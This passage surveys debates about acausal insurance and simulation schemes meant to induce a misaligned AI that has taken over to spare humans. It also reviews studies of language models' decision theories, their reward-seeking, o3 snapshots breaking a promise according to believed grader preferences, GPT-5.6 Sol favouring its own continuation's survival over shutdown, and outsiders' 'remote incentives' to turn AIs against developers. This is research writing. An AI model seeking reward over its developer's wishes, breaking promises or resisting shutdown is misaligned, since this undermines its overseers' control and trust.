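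Matolcsi thought the hidden simulations would still be useful, because an AI might eventually discover that it had no friendly neighbors within reach. It would then know that nobody was coming to buy the humans, but it could still be in a simulation run by people it would never have met otherwise.

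## 2024 to 2025: insurance agreed before the mathematics is worked out

Matolcsi's scheme works only if civilizations that keep control of their AI are common enough to compensate the AIs that defeat the others. Humans who kept control in another history may be too rare, so the debate turned to a wider group that included aliens. In the discussion of *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Greenblatt described an insurance pool of civilizations that don't yet know whether they will keep control of the AI they are building. Those that keep control compensate the AIs that defeated the others, and in return those AIs spare the people they have defeated. In an earlier debate with Soares, another commenter had called this kind of arrangement a "mutual insurance pact of evolved minds". Matolcsi said that if he rewrote his essay, he would put more emphasis on describing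 his own plan as insurance.

A civilization belongs to the pool if it would contribute after surviving. The members never sign anything or contact each other beforehand. The survivors work out which defeated civilizations would have contributed, and contribute only on behalf of those.

### Three planets

Greenblatt illustrated the pool with three planets, each home to a different species. Each species has an independent 50% chance of losing control to an AI, and would give up as much as a thousandth of its future resources to avoid being killed. The pool raises each species' chance of survival from 50% to 87.5%, because they all survive unless all three lose control, which has a 1 in 8 chance.

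The premium is easily large enough. If only one planet wins, it has two AIs to compensate. If each AI gives up a billionth of its resources by sparing the people on its planet, the winner could use a thousandth of its own resources to give them both 500,000 times what they gave up. Greenblatt put the planets in the same universe, so the winner and the AIs can eventually meet and trade in the ordinary way.

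As in Matolcsi's scheme, a species that has kept control of its AI no longer needs rescuing and has no selfish reason to give anything in return. An AI that foresees this will not expect to receive anything, so its reason to spare humans can disappear because of what the species learns, even if the AI learns nothing new about its own situation.

Matolcsi hoped that the pool could also cover differences in wealth. Young civilizations don't know how large their universe is compared with others, so they might all agree that those in large universes will help those in small ones. But if there is a largest universe and its inhabitants discover that they live in it, they will know that nobody richer will ever rescue them, and they would then help others only out of charity.

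### What the pool could pay

Soares restated Greenblatt's argument with numbers. Each survivor gives up a millionth of its resources. Only one member in a thousand survives, so each survivor has to divide this among about a thousand losers. The AI then values the payment at a thousandth of its face value, to allow for distance, the difficulty of arranging the trade and the need to beat rival offers. This leaves

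1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,000,000,

or one trillionth of a universe for each defeated civilization.

By the earlier estimates, that would be enough to keep people as uploads, but a month's delay would lose the AI about 17 times as much.

Most of the shortfall comes from the thousandfold discount, which is only a round number. Without it, each AI would receive a billionth of a universe, enough to make up for a five-year delay. The pool could still cover a month's delay if the discount were about 60, or if it stayed at 1,000 and members raised their premium to one part in 60,000. That premium is more than 100 times the one part in ten million that Matolcsi thought people could easily raise. Greenblatt had earlier suggested a calculation in which evolved species control 1% of all resources and spend a millionth of that share on saving others, which gives one part in 100 million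 before any discount.

An offer too small to save humans in every branch might still save them in some. Soares suggested that the AI could toss quantum coins and keep humans alive in a fraction of branches. If the pool covered a seventeenth of what the AI would lose by sparing humans, the AI could spare them in one branch out of 17. Soares expected the real fraction to be far smaller. He thought the chance of being spared would mean about as little to the people involved as the chance that someone who dies in a car crash will wake up in a simulation run by a kindly stranger.

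He also doubted that alien members would bargain for what humans wanted. For example, they might trade with the AI to have it give every human complete freedom and a supply of wishes, and many people might not survive having them granted.

### The smoker who wants insurance

Soares mainly objected that civilizations don't stay ignorant of their own chances. The competent ones need only think a little longer to discover that they are competent. He compared humanity to a lifelong smoker who has a grapefruit-sized tumor in his throat and now wants to join an insurance pool against cancer. The man could argue that the others would have let him in before any of them knew who was ill. They would answer that they had never smoked, and he would have to rely on their charity.

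Greenblatt replied that the man should have joined when he was ten, before he started smoking. People often buy life insurance while they are young and healthy because it will be harder to get later. Greenblatt also imagined a society in which every child has a one in ten chance of growing up to own a galaxy. If all the children promised to give away a millionth of any galaxy they came to own, the nine in ten who never owned one could have excellent health care. Greenblatt blamed the lack of such schemes in real life on irrationality, legal obstacles and adverse selection, in which people who know they are bad risks are the most eager to join.

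In Greenblatt's clearest case, every planet currently puts its risk of an AI takeover at 50%. With a little thought, each could learn that its risk is either 99.99999% or 0.0000001%. They would all prefer to agree on the insurance before doing this thinking.

If half the planets are safe and half are doomed, and they all join before learning which they are, there is about one survivor for each loser, so a premium of a millionth provides each loser with almost a millionth of a universe. If they think first, the safe planets learn that they have only a one in a billion chance of needing help, and many will leave. Only one in ten million of the doomed planets survives, so if all the safe ones leave, the same premium provides each loser with about a ten-trillionth of a universe, which would make up for a delay of about four hours. Hirshleifer described this kind of harm from information.

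Greenblatt compared the choice to a counterfactual mugging that depends on the 20th digit of pi, which anyone can look up. The planets can likewise calculate their risk without new observations. If an updating planet finds that it is safe, it will leave the pool. A logically updateless planet will stay and keep contributing even then, because the agreement looked good before it did the calculation.

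### A deal that thinking too hard would cancel

Soares accepted that an agent can have good reason to pay in such cases, but he denied that the reason has to do with commitments. In a puzzle by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver who is good at reading people finds a hitchhiker stranded in the desert and will drive him to town only if he expects the hitchhiker to pay on arrival. Soares would pay even if he had promised nothing, because when he pictures himself refusing at the cash machine, he pictures himself dying in the desert. He expected competent civilizations to reason the same way about points in their own history where things could have gone wrong, and to pay whoever would have saved them there. He doubted that this would lead them to pay for a civilization like ours.

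Soares then proposed a test for deals that require ignorance. To earn a reward for a choice that doesn't depend on a certain fact, an agent has to give up using that fact. It should accept only if the reward is worth more than the information, and it has to make this comparison without using the fact. A distant digit of pi is useful for very little, so an agent can usually ignore it with little loss. But some facts are closely tied to how the agent reasons about everything. Soares thought an agent should refuse to ignore those, and should distrust any offer that is void if the agent reads the terms closely or thinks too hard.

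We can try this test on Greenblatt's planets. Suppose rescue is worth a thousandth of a planet's future resources to its inhabitants, and the premium is a millionth. A planet that joins without knowing its risk has about an even chance of losing a millionth or gaining a thousandth. If it could find out its risk first and still collect the insurance when it was doomed, it would avoid the premium whenever it was safe, saving half a millionth on average. That is about a thousandth of what the insurance is worth. If the planet only has to ignore its own risk when deciding whether to pay, it should join.

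Soares's objection is therefore strongest if a civilization can't separate its risk from its ability to reason. He thought it couldn't, because competence affects both its risk and how well it can judge an insurance offer. To ignore its own competence, it would have to consider the offer no more skillfully than an incompetent civilization would, and it might then miss a much better deal.

As an example of such a deal, Soares described a competent civilization containing a small group of rebels who have a slight chance of seizing power and releasing an AI before it is ready. The civilization knows these rebels well and can work out what their AI would want, so it could offer that AI a trade directly. He expected competent civilizations to find many uses like this for the resources they set aside for insurance, which might leave nothing for strangers.

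Greenblatt answered that the pool could consist entirely of civilizations that look as likely to fail as ours does, so it wouldn't need to deceive anyone more competent than humans. Greenblatt took Soares's estimate of the risk to be about 85%, which leaves a 15% chance that humans would be among the survivors who have to honor the agreement. Even in the worst tenth of cases, Greenblatt thought Soares should expect more than one civilization in a thousand to keep control of its AI. Greenblatt put humanity's risk at 35% and guessed that 30% of similar civilizations would survive even in those worst cases. People also don't have to settle the terms now, because only the survivors will have to carry them out.

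The two sides also disagreed about how much humans would contribute to their own rescue. Matolcsi argued that if people today decide to carry out their side of the trade should they survive, this is evidence that others like them will do the same, so their own decision is partly what saves them. Soares compared this to a child who watches a firefighter save someone from a burning building and says they would do the same if they were big and strong. The child's reasoning may resemble the firefighter's, but the child deserves almost none of the credit. Matolcsi thought the comparison suited rescuers from a very different civilization, but that the decisions of people today would be much more closely linked to those of rescuers who were their genetic copies.

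### When everyone fails together

The pool can't help much if its members tend to fail together, just as an insurer that covers only houses on one flood plain can't help much after a flood, because all its customers claim at once. Suppose the risks to the three planets in the example all depend on a single mathematical fact about how hard it is to align an AI. Then either all three survive or all three lose, and each still has a 50% chance of surviving, the same as without the pool. Spreading the members across distant galaxies or Everett branches wouldn't help, because mathematics is the same everywhere.

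Soares thought there was a "decent chance" that failures would be extremely correlated. In many of the cases where he expected humans to lose, a far wiser and better organized civilization could have aligned its AI, but Earth was nowhere near able to. Aliens who looked as doomed as humans would then be doomed for the same reason. He thought joining a pool with them would be little better than joining a pool of all the ways human history could have gone over the past 12,000 years.

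Greenblatt's figure of one survivor in a thousand is a guess about how bad this correlation could be. If only one civilization in a million survives in the bad cases, a premium of a millionth gives each defeated civilization a trillionth of a universe, even before any discount.

### Trading with a successor that never exists

If alignment is too hard for every member of the pool, the only civilizations that could reward an AI for sparing humans are ones that would have survived if the mathematics had been different. James Faville, who worked at CLR, argued in a reply to Greenblatt and Soares that agents could still trade with these civilizations.

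Faville began by asking who would do the trading. Present-day humans can't predict aliens or make their own choices depend on what aliens do. The aligned AI that humans would build if they solved alignment could do both, so Faville took this successor to be the real party to the insurance. But if distant agents trade only with agents that actually exist, and humans were never going to solve alignment, they won't trade with this successor.

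Faville expected many agents to be less strict. Suppose a distant AI's prior, from before it knew how hard alignment was, gives the successor a 15% chance of existing. If the successor exists, it will give this AI ten planets. In return, the AI must spend one planet on saving humans if the successor doesn't exist. On that prior, the deal has an expected gain of 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 planets and an expected loss of 0.85 × 1 = 0.85 planets, so the AI should accept. If it later works out that the successor could never have existed, it knows it will lose a planet and get nothing, but a logically updateless AI spends the planet anyway.

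On this view, what matters is how likely the successor seemed beforehand, not the tiny branch weights that Soares had calculated for human survivors. Faville thought that dealing with agents that may not exist would also give an AI many more partners to choose from. Some of them, like humans, would care so much about avoiding disaster that they would offer very good terms. But the AI would often give something up for a partner that turns out not to exist, so the terms must be good enough to make up for this, as Omega's are in counterfactual mugging.

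Faville acknowledged that agents buying insurance for themselves might be more cautious. They want to be safe whatever happens, and a promise from someone who may never exist doesn't guarantee that, so they would probably prefer partners that are certain to exist. But they could first make risky trades that increase their resources on average, then use those resources to buy more reliable protection.

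To answer Soares's objection about competence, Faville divided the relevant facts into physical and logical ones. Physical facts describe what has happened in a civilization's history, down to the arrangement of its atoms. Logical facts determine what kind of AI a civilization with that history will build. Someone could know the physical facts without knowing the logical ones, just as a person can see where every chess piece stands and still not know which side would win with perfect play, even though the position and the rules already determine the result.

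A trading partner could therefore use every physical fact about humanity up to roughly the present day, as long as it ignored some of the logical facts that would tell it the outcome. It would also have to exclude physical facts from the takeover onward, since those would reveal the outcome too. Faville thought ignoring these logical facts was much like ignoring a digit of pi. They may be connected to how humans reason, as Soares had argued, but a superintelligent successor's thinking doesn't depend on its makers' competence.

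This is a good reply to the claim that the fact is too basic to ignore, but it doesn't show that an AI would choose to ignore it. As critics of updatelessness had pointed out, AIs with different priors may ignore different facts. An AI that started with a much lower estimate of humanity's chances (below 1 in 11 in the example) would reject the same offer. An AI that learned how hard alignment was before it became updateless would also have no reason to accept.

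Faville wasn't sure how many AIs built on Earth would be updateless, and listed other ways the trade could fail. Finding agents like the successor might take more resources than the trade was worth. An AI might have a better offer that required everything it owned, or it might strongly dislike carrying out its side of the deal. The successor might also restrict a partner's use of the planets so heavily that the planets lost most of their value.

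Even so, Faville guessed that if misaligned AI took over and humans didn't survive in some way that took fewer resources, there was a 30% chance that they would largely survive through an insurance trade. Faville also gave a 15% chance of survival through something like evidential cooperation in large worlds, and 10% through similar schemes with more important differences. Faville called these "rough credences" and didn't calculate them.

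### Simulations with altered mathematics

Faville's argument requires an AI to ignore a mathematical fact that it knows. The 2025 essay *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* proposes making the AI doubt that it knows the fact. Matolcsi had briefly suggested tampering with a simulated AI's estimate of how likely humans were to succeed. The essay extends this idea to any part of mathematics or logic that could reveal who controls the outside world.

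Simulators can't make 2 + 2 equal 5, but they can edit the minds inside a simulation. They can stop an AI from thinking about certain parts of mathematics and give it false mathematics instead, then adjust everything it observes so that predictions based on it come true. If the AI notices a contradiction, they can return its mind to an earlier state and edit it so that it doesn't notice the next time.

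The most important facts to alter are those that determine who ends up ruling the universe, which the essay calls "Kingmaker Logic". For example, the simulators could make it look certain that alignment is hard and that misaligned AIs always win. In another example, a group of old women rule a world in which magic works. Whenever the women try to reason about physics from first principles, the simulators make them believe they have proved that magic should exist.

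The rulers of such a world think nobody can challenge them. The simulators watch how the rulers treat anyone weaker. They reveal themselves to kind rulers and give them a large share of real resources. Cruel rulers receive much less, but the simulators don't punish them. If the rulers try to torture someone, the simulators replace the victim with an actor.

This could deal with the problem of members who all fail together. Suppose an AI starts out thinking that alignment is equally likely to be easy everywhere or hard everywhere. If it is hard, 100 civilizations lose control to 100 real AIs, each of which eventually proves that alignment is hard. If it is easy, 100 civilizations survive, and each runs one altered simulation in which an AI finds a false proof that alignment is hard. Either way, 100 AIs have such a proof, so an AI that has one should still think there is a 50% chance that it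 is in a simulation. If the simulators hadn't altered the mathematics, it could have concluded from the proof that almost nobody had survived to reward it.

The AI doesn't have to be updateless for this to work. It can act on everything it learns, because it can no longer calculate whether anyone will reward it. Its uncertainty about mathematics has become uncertainty about where it is, as in Nesov's version of counterfactual mugging, where Omega alters the agent's program. But the result depends heavily on how many survivors would run these simulations. If the 100 survivors ran only one simulation between them, the chance that the AI was in it would fall to 1 in 101.

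The essay's author expected the AI to see an altered simulation as no more than a remote possibility that it couldn't rule out, but thought this would be enough to make it use a billionth of the universe to be kind to humans. With 10²² stars in reach, that is ten trillion stars. If the AI put the chance at one in a trillion, however, the reward would have to be worth more than 1,000 universes to it. The essay suggests that the outside world could be large enough to offer vastly more. This might not persuade an AI with a limit on how much it can value any outcome.

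One critic objected that a civilization that had never struggled with alignment would have no reason to run such tests, and that humans couldn't edit every part of a superintelligence's thinking. The author replied that any group that feared losing a conflict completely would have a similar motive. The author added that humans could wait until they had a friendly superintelligence to do the editing, and could also test less intelligent rulers.

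The author saw another advantage in deals that depend on an unknown mathematical fact. Trades between real branches only exchange happy lives for paperclips, but these deals also reduce risk for both sides. The AI gets something if alignment turns out to be easy, and humans get something if it is hard. This matters to those who want to avoid losing everything, but not to an AI that values each additional planet equally.

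### Which altered worlds to count

Matolcsi thought the idea might work but doubted that an AI could tell what the simulators wanted. If they descend from humans in a branch much like its own, it can make a reasonable guess. If even logic might be false, it has little basis for guessing. The simulators could be made of crystal and care only that nobody breaks rocks. They might want the AI to create new beings rather than protect existing ones.

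The essay's author answered that the AI could be kind to every weaker agent, since there were enough stars for all of them. The author added that simulators who enjoyed suffering would probably be rare, because evolution tends to produce beings with broadly similar interests. Matolcsi replied that there would not be enough room if "agent" could mean almost anything and the AI also had to provide for agents that didn't exist yet. He added that beings in a world with different mathematics might not have evolved, so he couldn't say how many would enjoy torture.

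One possible solution is to give more weight to simple rules, such as "be kind to existing agents", than to complicated ones. Matolcsi wasn't sure this was safe, because in a world with different mathematics, longer rules might be more probable than shorter ones and the probabilities might still add up to 1. The author then suggested that simulators could alter only the facts about how likely the AI was to defeat humans, and reward the AI directly for sharing with humans. Matolcsi thought this could work, but he wasn't sure the word "human" would still have a clear meaning in such a world.

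The author also conceded that some alterations are impossible to imagine. For example, anyone who tries to work out what would follow if 2 + 2 were 5 has to use ordinary arithmetic.

Matolcsi preferred to start with partners whose wishes are easier to guess. The first deal could be among the winners, whether humans or AIs, in all the branches that have split since the day ChatGPT came out. That date is obvious enough that each of them might expect the others to choose it too. Together they could then trade with the winners in branches that split earlier, then with worlds where the physical facts were different, and finally with worlds where the mathematics was different. Each step would be harder than the last, because the participants would have less in common and fewer obvious places to draw the line. Matolcsi thought trades across different mathematics were worth attempting eventually,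 but he saw a good chance that they wouldn't work at all, and wrote that he had no idea how to please whoever held power in a world where 2 + 2 = 5.

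## 2024 to 2026: whether AI systems follow the decision rules that the trade needs

A deal between branches that have already split works only if the AIs in it respond to partners they can't affect, and an AI that follows causal decision theory (CDT) doesn't. Suppose a distant civilization might give such an AI ten planets, and sparing humans would lose it one. The AI treats the chance of the gift as fixed, because nothing it does can affect the civilization. If it puts that chance at 60%, it expects to gain six planets if it kills the humans and five if it spares them, so it kills them. It would do the same at any other percentage.

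Such an AI can still respond to simulators, because if it is in a simulation, sparing the humans there would cause the simulators to reward it. Nelson and Matolcsi's schemes could therefore work on a causal reasoner. Cooperation by correlation would not work, and neither would insurance deals that the AI must honor after learning that it will get nothing in return.

### An AI that rewrites itself

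A causal reasoner has a motive to change its own decision rule. Suppose an AI plays Newcomb's problem twice, once with a predictor who examined it in March and once with a predictor who will examine it in May. In April, the AI gets a chance to rewrite its code. The rewrite will affect what the May predictor sees, so the new code takes only the opaque box in the May predictor's game. The rewrite can't change what the March predictor saw, so the new code takes both boxes in the March predictor's game. If both predictors are accurate, the AI ends up with $1,001,000. An agent that took only the opaque box both times would have $2,000,000.

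Commenters on *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, an essay about training a Chinese language model, call this kind of agent "son-of-CDT". It honors only predictions that its rewrite helped to cause. If a civilization beyond the reach of any signal predicts how AIs from planets like Earth behave, the AI's rewrite can't affect that prediction, even if the civilization makes it a million years later. The AI could therefore bargain with aliens who might one day meet it and read its code, but not with agents it can never affect, unless it thought it might be a copy they were running to make their prediction.

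An AI that rewrites itself after defeating humanity also can't enter older bargains. It already knows that it won, so it has no reason to write a successor that gives up resources to insure against losing.

Some tests of cooperation involve only deals that a causal reasoner can make. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models wrote programs to play games such as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and each program received its opponent's code before play began. The models wrote programs that analyzed that code and adapted to it. A causal reasoner has good reason to write a program that rewards cooperation, because the opponent can read it and respond. Doing well at these games is therefore weak evidence that a model would trade with someone it could never contact.

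### What models say about decision theory

In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues introduced a set of multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems, now called DTBench. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, 407 of the questions have correct answers, and random guessing scores 40% on them. Another 130 ask about a model's own attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking only the opaque box. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the questions with correct answers right.

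More capable models tend to prefer evidential decision theory (EDT) to CDT. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) credits Oesterheld's group with first establishing this trend and notes that Anthropic found it again when evaluating Claude Opus 4.7. When the Kimi researchers asked models to name the correct decision theory, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory (FDT) 100 times out of 100. An agent that follows FDT, a close relative of updateless decision theory, chooses as if it were setting the output of every process that reasons in the same way.

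These answers may reflect the models' training data. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal check, found that the major models all took one box in Newcomb's problem, and suggests that people who write about decision theory online may favor that choice. A commenter on the Kimi essay thought models were giving answers likely to please users, since people who bring up FDT are usually fans of it.

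The benchmark also provides little evidence about updatelessness, which an AI would need to keep its side of the deal after learning that it would get no reward. Cooper examined 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT, and the updating and updateless versions of EDT clearly disagreed on only two. One of the benchmark's developers wanted to add updatelessness but said it wasn't a priority, and expected to focus on agents that ignore some of their observations. That focus would cover a deal based on a coin toss, but not one based on a digit of pi or on how hard alignment is.

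Other questions measure more than one thing. In one, an assistant notices that Alice's program will produce an agent that behaves more like a causal reasoner than an evidential one. When asked whether the assistant must warn her, Opus 4.7 answered no all four times. The benchmark counts this as the CDT answer, but someone who preferred EDT could also think a warning was unnecessary.

### How models treat their copies

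Perrault and Wilder tested what models do when their choices affect other models in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (October 2026). Each model played an AI that earned credits for completing tasks, paid 10 credits a round for its computing, and was shut down if its balance fell below zero. It chose between packages that gave different amounts to itself and to another model. The prompt described the other model as, for example, a continuation of the player, a "fork" of it, or a model with different weights.

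GPT-5.6 Sol valued a credit for its continuation or its fork as much as one for itself. It was usually willing to be shut down if its continuation would gain 10,000 credits, but almost never if its fork would. The two descriptions were identical apart from the words "continuation" and "fork", so the difference can't be due to how well Sol could predict the other model. Perrault and Wilder conclude that Sol cared more about a model it saw as close to itself.

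In another version, the models were told that the test would run many times and that success meant a high average number of credits. Copies that expected each other to choose alike could then all do better by being generous. Sol instead became much less generous and mostly tried to maximize its own credits in the current round. GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, also cooperated less.

In the basic version, Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to nearly every kind of partner, whether or not future partners would find out. When told in the prompt that there would be repeated tests, it began to value credits for its copies more than credits for other models. Perrault and Wilder take this as some evidence of cooperation based on similarity, which they didn't see in the other two models. They warn that small changes in framing can alter these models' behavior dramatically, so the results may not carry over to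 new settings.

Fable's general generosity is closer to kindness than to trade. Such generosity might lead an AI to spare humans even without a reward, but a misaligned AI might lack it.

Kundu and colleagues tested correlation more directly by telling nine models how similar their opponent was, from 0% to 100%, before a single prisoner's dilemma. Without this information, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the nine never cooperated at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but its cooperation fell back to zero as similarity rose further.

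The written reasoning suggests that the models were mostly pursuing their own payoff. Some treated the similarity score as the chance that the other player would make the same choice, and used it to calculate the expected value of cooperating. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player's choice as independent of its own.

However, several models also responded to meaningless scores. When the researchers said the score came from dice rolls or coin tosses, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B identified it as noise. Even those two cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. An AI considering a trade with a distant civilization would have to estimate the correlation itself, without a score, and these models are bad at identifying when similarity matters.

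No model in these games had to decide whether to give something up after learning that nobody would reward it. The models' behavior is therefore evidence about cooperation by correlation, but almost none about counterfactual mugging.

### Training against copies

Training can also change which decision theory a model prefers. The Kimi essay describes an experiment that trained Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each copy got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 and the other lost 1. The training scored each answer by its average payoff against other answers from the same model, then reinforced answers that scored above the group's average.

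Suppose the model cooperates 90% of the time. Cooperating then scores 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8 on average, and defecting scores 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Training therefore makes defection more common, even though the copies all score 0 once they all defect. Like a causal reasoner, it evaluates each answer with the other copies' choices held fixed.

The training also changed Kimi's answers to abstract questions. Afterward, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct theory. When asked whether it was irrational to cooperate with a copy, it answered yes 18 times out of 20, but never before training. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from EDT to CDT and two moved the other way.

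The researchers designed the training to produce this effect with as few resources as possible, and they don't know how strong it would be in ordinary training. Other training methods could have the opposite effect. If developers rewarded a team of copies for its total score, cooperation would do better than defection. One commenter thought companies would have strong commercial reasons to train models this way, and that doing so would push models toward EDT or FDT, the main theories the commenter knew of that support cooperating with copies. Another replied that companies only need AIs that behave like son-of-CDT. Such an AI could work well with copies from the same company and still ignore a civilization it could never meet.

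### Rewards from outside the company

An AI trained by reinforcement may come to care about the reward itself. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* by training two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that its grader rewarded a certain way of writing code while OpenAI's leadership preferred the alternative. The other copy's documents implied the reverse. If the two copies then wrote code differently, each in the way its supposed grader rewarded, their beliefs about the reward must have influenced them.

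The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, applied this to snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Later snapshots sided more strongly with the supposed grader. In another test, the model had to promise not to use a tool that it needed for its task. What the model believed the grader rewarded affected whether it kept the promise much more in a late snapshot than in an early one. So even a false belief about who rewards what, learned from documents, can change a model's behavior.

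Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes AIs that want things like high reward or deployment. These AIs are often easy to satisfy, so other AIs or people seeking power could win them over. This might be possible from outside the AI company, through "remote incentives" that don't require access to its systems.

An outsider could do this with a promise like Nelson's, to run copies of the AI later and reward those that did what the outsider wanted. If the AI couldn't tell whether it was one of the copies, the promise would give it a reason to disobey its developer. The descendants of humans could use such a promise to protect people, but someone hostile could use it to turn the AI against its developer, which is why Redwood Research treats these incentives as a danger.

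The experiment on o3 gives this argument only limited support, because its documents described the grader in the model's own training, not a distant agent whose existence the model had to infer. The Kimi essay also cites an argument by Alex Mallen, an AI safety researcher, that reward-seeking models are likely to become causal reasoners. If so, distant agents could influence these models by running copies of them, but not through correlation alone.

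### Whether reflection would change the rule

A later AI might examine its own decision rule and replace it. If all such AIs ended up with the same rule wherever they started, the answers today's models give would matter less. More capable models tend to favor causal decision theory (CDT) less, which is some evidence that later AIs would converge on one rule. CDT also implies that an agent should replace it, so an AI that can edit itself is unlikely to keep it unchanged.

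An AI judges a replacement decision rule by the rule it already has. A causal reasoner favors only changes with good effects, so it would choose son-of-CDT, which would give it no reason to honor older bargains. Better reasoning wouldn't necessarily lead it to change its rule again. Human experts haven't agreed on a decision theory either. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) describes Newcomb's problem as one of the most controversial in the field and notes that many theorists argue for a favorite theory without specifying an objective measure of success. If the theories disagree about what counts as success, greater intelligence may not settle which one to use. Even AIs that all became updateless might differ over which facts to ignore, as critics of updatelessness had argued.

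Reflection could also weaken an evidential reasoner's motive to cooperate. In the game used to train Kimi, suppose a model knows only that it either always cooperates or always defects. It should cooperate, because its copy will do the same. If it considers every rate of cooperation equally likely, its choice is weaker evidence about its copy, and with these payoffs it should defect. If it has tested itself so often that it knows its exact rate, its choice gives it no new evidence about its copy. An AI that can rewrite its own code could easily run such tests.
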